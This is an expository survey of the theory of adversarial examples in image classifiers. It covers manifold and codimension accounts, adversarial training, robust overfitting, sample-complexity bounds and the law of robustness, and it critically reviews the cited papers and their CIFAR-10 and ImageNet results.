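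Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with their activation function were much more robust than ReLU networks on real data. This is good evidence that gradient training doesn't always lead to fragile networks, but weaker evidence about the deep networks on the leaderboards, whose layers learn features much more complicated than the centre of a cluster.

### Adversarially trained networks

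The proofs about trained networks assume an ordinary loss on clean examples, so they don't apply to adversarial training. In the example with 100 clusters, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 would rule out the two networks that need smaller weights, since neither can classify every attacked centre correctly, however large its weights are made. A preference for small weights would then apply only among more robust solutions. The theorems don't show which of these solutions training would reach, or how well its robustness would generalize to new images.

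In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues noted that theory had not yet explained why networks trained to resist one-step attacks can still fail against attacks with several steps. Daniely's 2025 theorem doesn't explain this either, because it still requires random weights in at least the first layer.

The gradient's accuracy over short distances is the part of the argument most likely to hold after adversarial training. Adversarial training makes the loss less curved around an image, so the gradient should be a better guide to any errors that remain. Consistent with this, a single gradient step lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about three quarters as much as 20 steps of PGD did.

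Measurements of the decision boundary also help explain why errors are easy to find. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. In the directions between these perturbations, the distance to the boundary also varied less than it did for ordinary networks. An attacker therefore has a broad stretch of boundary to aim at and doesn't need one exact direction.

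Adversarial training reduced the number of directions in which an attack stays hard to see. Perturbations became noticeable at about the 20th direction in the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th in the ordinary network.

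## Do the errors lie in directions that natural images do not use?

The perturbations that fool ordinary networks lie almost entirely in directions along which natural images barely vary. But so does a random perturbation, because natural images barely vary along nearly all directions in image space. It is much less clear that networks are especially vulnerable in these directions, or that the errors left after adversarial training lie there.

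### Codimension

Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a sheet of paper has two dimensions in a three-dimensional room. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d, the codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold.

Most of the variation in photographs lies in a small fraction of the possible directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, and 216 directions for 95%. If the images lay exactly in that 216-dimensional subspace, their codimension (the number of directions they don't use) would be 2,856 out of 3,072. But the other 5% of the variance puts a typical image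 at an ℓ2 distance of about 3 from the subspace, since CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. That distance is six times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a key source of adversarial examples is codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the data manifold. To resist changes of size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all d dimensions of the input space, but the training images lie only along its centre.

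They tested this on two circles in a plane, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. To raise the codimension, they added coordinates that were zero for every point. The task stayed the same, yet attacks on ordinarily trained networks became steadily more effective. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, stayed almost perfectly accurate on the same altered points. Moving a point along an unused coordinate adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so it doesn't change which one is closest.

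Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how close the perturbations were to being perpendicular to the circle. The last column below is an independent calculation of the same measure for random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In high codimension, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the manifold, so the angles are not evidence that attacks prefer unused directions. At codimension 1, the perpendicular runs straight between the two circles, so any effective attack would take that direction anyway.

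### Training on balls around the data

Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget covers a ball around each training point, and these balls may fill very little of the tube. For n training points on a k-dimensional manifold of volume V, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls cover at most a share

π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1) × nε^k/V

of it, as long as the manifold doesn't curve too sharply. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a flat sheet (k = 2), this simplifies to 2πnε²/(dV).

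The data lay on two parallel squares, each with sides of length 20 and set 2 apart, with 450 training points between them. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares, but by the formula they cover at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.12% in 3,072. A point at the center of four neighboring training points is at the edge of their balls, so any step straight off the square from there leaves all four.

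Networks adversarially trained on these squares with a budget of 1 were still easy to fool with smaller changes, and became easier to fool as the codimension rose. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors. The test was severe because every test point was one of those midpoints. Training on denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped the networks, but they still did worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 points.

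They also prove that, for two flat k-dimensional sheets, guaranteeing robustness through balls takes at least 2^(k/2) times as many points as a nearest-neighbour classifier needs. For k = 20, that factor is 1,024.

The proofs allow the network to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, which real networks don't do. Almost no CIFAR-10 test image lies within 8 levels per value of a training image, yet the best network classifies 75% of attacked test images correctly. The theorems show that training on balls guarantees little, but networks can do much better than that.

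### The best boundary depends on the norm

The shape of the tube depends on the norm, and so does the boundary that stays farthest from the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example is a pair of concentric spheres with radii r₁ and r₂. The best boundary for ℓ2 attacks is a sphere halfway between them. To find the best one for ℓ∞ attacks, rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube then lies on the boundary. Its height Δ above the pole satisfies

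(d + 3)Δ² + 4r₁Δ = r₂² − r₁².

If two classes lie on concentric spheres of radii 1 and 3, the sphere halfway between them is an ℓ2 distance of 1 from both in any dimension. The decision boundary with the best ℓ∞ robustness is closer to the inner sphere's pole, at a distance of 0.65 in 10 dimensions, 0.26 in 100 and 0.05 in 3,072. A classifier with the best possible ℓ∞ robustness can therefore fail under a very small ℓ2 perturbation.

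Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to dispute Schott and colleagues' claim that the MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues had overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. They argue that the network behaved exactly as it was trained to. The norms do conflict, but the threshold filters in the network's first layer explain its weakness more specifically.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argued that high dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier fragile, and proposed boundary tilting as the cause of this fragility. A boundary can separate the classes well and still lie close to the data if it is tilted along directions in which the data barely vary.

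Suppose one class has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, and both have values very near zero on m other coordinates. The boundary x₁ = 0 is a distance of 1 from each class. If the classifier also gives each of the other coordinates a weight t, it labels the data in the same way, but the distance shrinks to

1/√(1 + mt²).

A single unused coordinate must have a weight of 10 to bring the boundary within 0.1, whereas 3,000 unused coordinates with weights of only 0.2 each bring it within 0.09.

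*Adversarial Examples, Explained* (KDnuggets, 2018) uses a similar two-class problem to argue that fragility doesn't require high dimension, since a tilted boundary is fragile even in two dimensions. That is correct, but high codimension makes it much easier to produce a fragile boundary by accident, because many slight tilts add up.

Slow learning could leave such tilts in place. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes fragility to the slowness of gradient descent in directions where the data vary little. In a linear model with a squared loss, a direction with 1/10,000 of the variance takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn. This slowness matters most when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, because a robust classifier then has to learn the low-variance ones.

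### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a curved boundary might end up so close to the data. Early in training, each correction pushes the boundary towards misclassified images, until it lies close to the whole image manifold. It then bends into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. An attacker only has to push an image across a dimple, and doesn't need to move it towards real images of another class.

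In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The boundary then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which could explain the loss of clean accuracy.

Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when they trained a small network on points along a line in two dimensions, and again on points on a plane in three dimensions. They also measured the average distance from test images to the boundary for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The distance fell over the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training, so much of the closeness comes from the random starting weights.

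Their main test on photographs used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing each of the k numbers slightly gives k directions that approximate the manifold near that image. They then ran three versions of PGD, one unrestricted, one confined to these directions, and one confined to directions perpendicular to them. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance to an error. The last column is calculated separately from the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, √(d/k) × r, for an attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace.

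| Images | d | k | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | On the manifold | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

Attacks along the manifold had to go about four to six times as far, but this does not by itself strongly support the model, because an attacker confined to any small set of directions has to go farther. The manifold's directions were easier to attack than random ones would have been on MNIST and ImageNet, and harder only on CIFAR-10. The angles that Shamir and colleagues measured follow the same pattern. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can handle it.

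The autoencoders also reconstructed images inaccurately. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, which is 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack's perturbation, so the autoencoders' directions may not match those of the true manifold. The test covered only two classes each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The appearance of the perturbations is better evidence that on-manifold and off-manifold directions differ. On-manifold attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 changed what the picture showed, for example by giving a plane the colours of a bird. Off-manifold attacks added what looked like faint noise around the object.

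### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues study a simple case in which the off-manifold weakness has a precise cause. Their ReLU network has one hidden layer of m units and is initialized like the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues. Training changes only the hidden units' weight vectors wᵢ. All the training data lie in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ directions unused.

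Each training example x changes wᵢ by a multiple of x. Every x lies in the subspace, so training never changes the part of wᵢ in the unused directions, which stays at its random starting value. This part does not affect the network's output on the data, but an attacker can use it by perturbing an input in those directions.

If a share a of the units is active at an input in the subspace, the slope of the output in the unused directions is very likely at least

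√(aℓ/(2d)).

With half the units active and 2,856 of 3,072 directions unused, the slope is 0.48. If it stayed constant, a step of about 2 would be enough to reverse an output of 1, whereas an input whose values have a typical size of 1 has a length of 55.

The slope can change as the input moves, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a successful perturbation exists. This perturbation adds the leftover weights of the units that push the output towards one class and subtracts those of the others. The same direction therefore works for many inputs. Unlike the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, theirs covers any input in the subspace and doesn't limit the number of training points.

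At realistic sizes, the proof that a successful perturbation exists gives a much weaker guarantee than the bound on the slope. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the wrong class, the guaranteed perturbation has a length of about 47 times the output. When the output is 1, that is almost as long as the input.

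Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller random weights or adding L2 regularisation makes the network more robust in the unused directions. L2 regularisation penalises the squared weights, which shrinks them slightly at every training step, and nothing in the data counteracts this shrinkage in the unused directions. Their experiments suggest that both remedies may also help deeper networks.

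Ordinary training recipes often include this penalty already. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to about 2% of its starting size over 78,000 steps, or 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Networks trained with such penalties are still easy to fool, so leftover random weights are probably not the main cause in practice. Photographs also vary at least slightly in most directions, which gives training some signal for changing the corresponding weights.

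Adversarial training changes them more directly, because its perturbed images leave the subspace. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to adversarially trained networks.

### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. In Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres experiment, for instance, the attack stayed on the sphere. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, distinguish these from regular adversarial examples, which they find leave the manifold.

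Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation. An altered image that stays on the manifold is still a natural-looking image, so an error there is like an ordinary test error that the attacker had to search for. Better generalisation should make such errors rarer, but they find that robustness to regular attacks is independent of generalisation. Shamir and colleagues point out that this and other early work on the subject relied on synthetic data and small image sets.

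The off-manifold account therefore can't explain every error, and it may explain fewer of them after adversarial training. In the dimpled model, deeper dimples move the boundary further from the manifold in directions that natural images don't use, but barely change its distance along the manifold. The attacker's best direction should then turn partly towards real images of another class. Consistent with this, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on a robust network sometimes produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. But people could still correctly label most of the images that the network got wrong.

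Shamir and colleagues ran their on- and off-manifold attacks only on ordinarily trained image networks. Running the same comparison on an adversarially trained network would directly test whether its errors lie in directions that natural images do not use.

### How much of image space does one class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the inputs that a network accepts, whether or not they resemble photographs. For each class, they define a "perceptual manifold", the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample this region as follows:

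1. Draw every colour value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, and clip its values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the probability passes 0.9, then keep the image.

They estimate the region's dimension from up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the samples' principal components:

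(λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The variance-based estimate of dimension equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. With a limited sample, this method gives only a lower bound on the dimension of high-dimensional sets.

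| Set of 32×32 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP's region for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Regions of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the region contains images that score at least 0.6. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short description. At 224×224, CLIP's regions had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. A string of random letters gave much the same result as a real description. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000.

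Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do, which they call "exponential misalignment". They argue that each class's region fills so much of the space that every image lies close to every class, and that no network can become robust until its regions have far fewer dimensions.

Two predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and the noise had to move farther to reach those regions. The average squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

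The samples also changed. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, they all looked like noise, and the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. For a network with 71.07%, some samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and the ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the search never produced a sample that the network confidently classified as a horse.

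### Does high dimension bring the region within reach?

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as an m-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, so it shrinks as m grows. For CIFAR-10, they choose radii between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the estimated volume of an ordinary network's region. The squared distance then falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula gives only about 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

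The standard budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, and even the closest ellipsoid is farther away than that. The model shows that higher-dimensional regions are closer, but not that they are close enough for an imperceptible attack.

This objection and those that follow are not Salvatore and colleagues' own, and the calculations are independent of theirs. The most serious concerns the sampling. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million samples of it would have a measured participation ratio of

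3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063,

almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. That network's samples start as noise and move very little, so their measured dimension is mostly that of the starting points. The search does show that the network will confidently assign almost any noise image to any class after a small change. But that is a finding about distance, and the measured dimension adds little to it. The link between dimension and distance is also partly built in, since samples that barely move must keep the dimension of the noise.

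A robust network's participation ratio can be low even when the samples still vary in every direction, because the ratio depends mostly on the few largest variances. If a search raised the variance of the noise from 1/12 to about 16 along one direction and left the other directions unchanged, the ratio would drop from 3,072 to about 264. A ratio of 250 therefore doesn't mean that the network's region has only 250 dimensions.

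The fixed threshold complicates the comparison between networks too. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60–70%, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. A robust network's region therefore leaves out most real photographs of the class, and the search has to go farther to reach it. Lower confidence alone could increase the distance and reduce the measured dimension. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would help to separate the effect of confidence from other differences between the networks.

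The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes photographs in a data set, not every image that a person would call a cat. A person would still see a cat in a photograph after faint noise was added in any direction. The set of images that people would call cats therefore has all 3,072 dimensions too, though it may have a far smaller volume than the model's.

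The evidence from the 18 networks is also only correlational. The networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and none was trained to have low-dimensional regions. A robust network is designed to resist small changes, so the search would probably have to move the noise farther whatever the region's dimension. Someone could test the causal claim by training networks to have lower-dimensional regions, without adversarial training, and then attacking them.

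Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from photographs of other classes gives only slightly shorter distances than starting from noise. For the most robust networks, the squared distances are in the hundreds. Yet an attacker limited to a squared distance of 3 can make such networks misclassify at least a fifth of the images they would otherwise get right. The distance to a confident example of one chosen class is therefore a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

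## How much data and how large a model would robustness need?

A network can resist attack on every training image and still fail on more than half of new ones. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked training images | – | 100% |
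| Clean test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Attacked test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network is large enough to classify all 50,000 training images correctly under attack, but the rule it learned is often not robust around other images. More data, a larger network or a better training method might each help. Theorists have tried to calculate how much data and how large a network robustness requires.

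### Robust overfitting

Training an ordinary network for too long usually does little harm, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it makes adversarially trained networks less robust. They adversarially trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. By the end of training, this had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it gave no sign of the lost robustness.

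The same thing happened on every data set they tried:

| Data set | Budget | Best accuracy under attack | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(The last ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of about nine points.)

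The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so a weak training attack doesn't explain the problem. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When stopped at its best point, plain adversarial training did as well under PGD as the TRADES loss, which researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than stopping early.

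Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from another collection to the training data, using an ordinary network to label them. With early stopping, this raised a smaller network's best accuracy under attack from 53.3% to 59.8%.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a problem in which one example is enough for good clean accuracy but not for robustness. Each input has d numbers, and an example of class y (+1 or −1) is

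x = yθ + σz.

The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The entries of z are independent standard Gaussian variables. The noise level is σ = c × d^(1/4) for a small constant c, so in high dimensions the noise in each number is much larger than the signal.

Suppose a learner sees one example and uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are θ plus noise. On a new example from class +1, with noise z′, the score is

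w·x′ = θ·θ + σθ·(z + z′) + σ²z·z′.

The first term is d, and the second is much smaller when d is large. The third has a typical size of σ²√d, which equals c²d. If c is small enough, the first term nearly always outweighs the other two, and the answer is right. With d = 3,072 and c = 0.6, the error rate is about 0.4%.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, as with any linear classifier. Most of each weight is noise of size σ, so ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd. The attack cancels the signal once ε exceeds about 1/(0.8σ), and this threshold shrinks like 1/d^(1/4) as the dimension grows. In the example with d = 3,072, a budget of 0.5 makes the classifier wrong on nearly 99% of inputs, though the attack changes each number by only about a ninth of the noise's standard deviation.

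Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attacker loses this advantage only when that noise is no larger than the signal, which requires n of order σ², or c²√d. In the same example, if every entry of θ is +1 or −1, averaging 12 examples brings the error rate under attack below 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learning method can do much better. Suppose θ is itself random, and an attacker makes the best possible estimate of it from the same n examples. If the attacker subtracts this estimate from every new example of class +1 and adds it to every new example of class −1, the two classes look identical to anyone who knows only those examples. Any classifier is then wrong half the time on average. The shift stays within the budget as long as n is below a constant times

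ε²√d/log d.

This lower bound is weak at the size of real images. With c = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the exact formula doesn't rule out learning from even one example at d = 3,072. At d = 150,528, it rules out learning from one example, but with two examples it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 1%. The calculation shows how the need for data can grow with dimension, but it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is too small.

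The result also depends on the noise being Gaussian. In a second model, every input number is +1 or −1, and one example is again enough for good clean accuracy. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits resemble this model. When Schmidt and colleagues added this kind of rounding step to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

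They also trained networks on different-sized subsets of the training data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. This result supports, more directly than the theorem does, the claim that robustness on photographs takes more data.

The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into how often the classifier is wrong on clean inputs and how often a small change alters its answer. Only the first requires labels to measure.

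### Adversarial training with too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a shortage of data can also reduce clean accuracy. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output for a whole number is the number itself. Inputs slightly above or below it should give the same output, so the correct function is a staircase.

Ordinary training on 40 examples learns a straight line, which is also correct at whole numbers missing from the training data. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each example, and the resulting function is often wrong where there are no examples. With 25,000 examples, the training data include every whole number, and adversarial training learns the staircase. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of training similarly shrank as the number of images grew.

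Adversarial training can even reduce accuracy under attack. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions. The first number in each input is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first number, by less than r/2, so the correct classifier is perfectly robust.

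When the training set is small, some combination of the noise coordinates separates its classes by chance. Training picks the classifier with the widest margin, which uses both the real signal and this noise. Adversarial training moves each example towards the true boundary, which weakens the signal but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier gives more weight to the noise.

For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error rate under attack is approximately

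Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/√(d/n)),

where ε_train and ε_test are the budgets in training and testing. Take r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test budget of 4.5. Ordinary training gives about 2% errors under attack, and adversarial training with the same budget gives about 31%.

Experiments with photographs showed the same reversal, though not for faint changes to every pixel. Clarysse and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack when there were fewer than about 200 training images and improved it when there were more. In an earlier version of their paper, they found a similar crossover on CIFAR-10 with an attack that blacks out a 2×2 square. These attacks remove information about the object. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with the usual ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training helps, so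 this effect doesn't explain the remaining errors there.

### The law of robustness

A larger network might be able to fit the data more smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how large it would have to be. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the network's output. Inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1. If a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions closely enough, then L must be at least of order

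√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely it fits the data. Fitting n examples takes only about n parameters in general, but fitting them with L near 1 takes about n × d.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The labels are partly random, and the network fits them better than the true average relationship would. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs come from a distribution with the isoperimetric property behind the impossibility theorems, or from a mixture of such distributions.
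- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't enormous.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to follow when the labels are randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional space. It can't equal both +1 and −1 on sizeable shares of the inputs, so it takes at least one of these values with probability below about e^(−d/L²). The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

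The bound is nearly tight, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough. A sum of smooth bumps, one centered on each of the n training points with a height equal to its label, fits the data robustly. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so the fit stores the whole training set.

Several later papers study the law of robustness under different conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of isoperimetry. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) considers networks whose weights can be any size, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) considers log-concave input distributions.

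### What the law implies for real images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Wang and colleagues' network has more parameters than that, at 267 million. Their 50 million synthetic images raise n × d to about 1.5 × 10¹¹, which is 575 times the number of parameters.

The right value of d may be much smaller than 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke show that for data on some curved surfaces, the law holds with d equal to the surface's dimension. They hope that real images have a similar "effective dimension", but nobody knows its value. The table uses two rough estimates for CIFAR-10: 216, the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance, and 20, for the images of one class.

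| Images fitted | Dimension | Parameters needed (n × d) | √(nd/p) for 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 10⁶ | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 216 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 0.2 |
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.8 |
| 50 million | 20 | 10⁹ | 1.9 |
| 50 million | 216 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6.4 |
| 50 million | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 24 |

The network is large enough for the original images at any of these dimensions. Yet a WideResNet of the same design, trained on those images alone, reached only 57.20% robust accuracy. The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but meeting it doesn't imply that training will find such a fit or that the fit will be right on new images.

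The extra synthetic images made the network more robust, even though under the law, fitting more images with the same network requires a steeper function. These are consistent because the law applies only to a network that memorises noise in its labels. Wang and colleagues' training run processed about 100 million images in total, so it used each synthetic image at most about twice on average. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping before a network fits the noise could avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite Rice and colleagues' results as support.

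They also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues had found that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% when a network reached 200,000 parameters, and rose to about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer than the roughly 60,000 needed just to fit the data, but the range of dimensions is wide enough that the test is easy to pass.

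"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that good robust networks for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, assuming training on the full collection of 14 million images. The usual benchmark has about a tenth as many images, which lowers the estimate to 10⁹ to 10¹⁰. The billion-parameter network that reached 71.0% accuracy under attack in 2024 is at the bottom of that range, although it trained on far more images than the benchmark contains. The comparison is also inexact because the law concerns ℓ2 distances, while these experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, and because the law applies to the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any photograph.

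### Problems that need exponentially large networks

The law of robustness concerns training images. If the two classes are well separated, a network with about N × d parameters is large enough to be robust on N training examples, where d is the input dimension. Resisting attacks on new inputs can require a much larger network. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove that for some problems the required size grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

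Their example starts with a grid of points on a flat sheet, at least 2ε apart. Each point moves slightly above or below the sheet, and its class is +1 if it moved up and −1 if it moved down. A linear classifier can separate the classes by height alone, but an attacker can push any point back onto the sheet and remove the height difference. A robust classifier must therefore determine each point's class from its position on the sheet, and the classes follow no pattern. With ε = 0.1, there are five positions along each axis of the sheet, which gives about 2 million points when the input has 10 dimensions and 2 × 10¹³ when it has 20.

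In this example, a learner would need both enough parameters and a training sample for nearly every grid point, since a point's class can't be inferred from the others. Photographs are very different, because neighbouring images usually show the same thing.

Li and colleagues get a better result for data on a manifold with k dimensions, where a network of size roughly exponential in k is enough. They also prove that some problems on such a manifold need at least about

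(2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters for ℓ∞ attacks, where 2ε is the distance between the classes. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart. With that distance and k = 20, the expression is below 1 and so rules out nothing. With k = 216, it gives about 3 × 10¹⁰, ignoring an unknown constant. Even then, the theorem shows only that some labelling of the manifold is this hard, which may have little to do with horses and trucks.

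### A limit on computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. They first show that data needn't be the main obstacle. If one classifier in a known list is robust, a learner can test every candidate on attacked training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, the list has about 2^d entries, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but testing every entry would take far too long when d is large.

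They then construct a problem for which a large class of faster methods also fails. A linear classifier learns it easily but isn't robust. The information needed for robustness lies in a few hidden directions. The two classes are far apart along them, but many of their averages, such as means and variances, match those of Gaussian noise.

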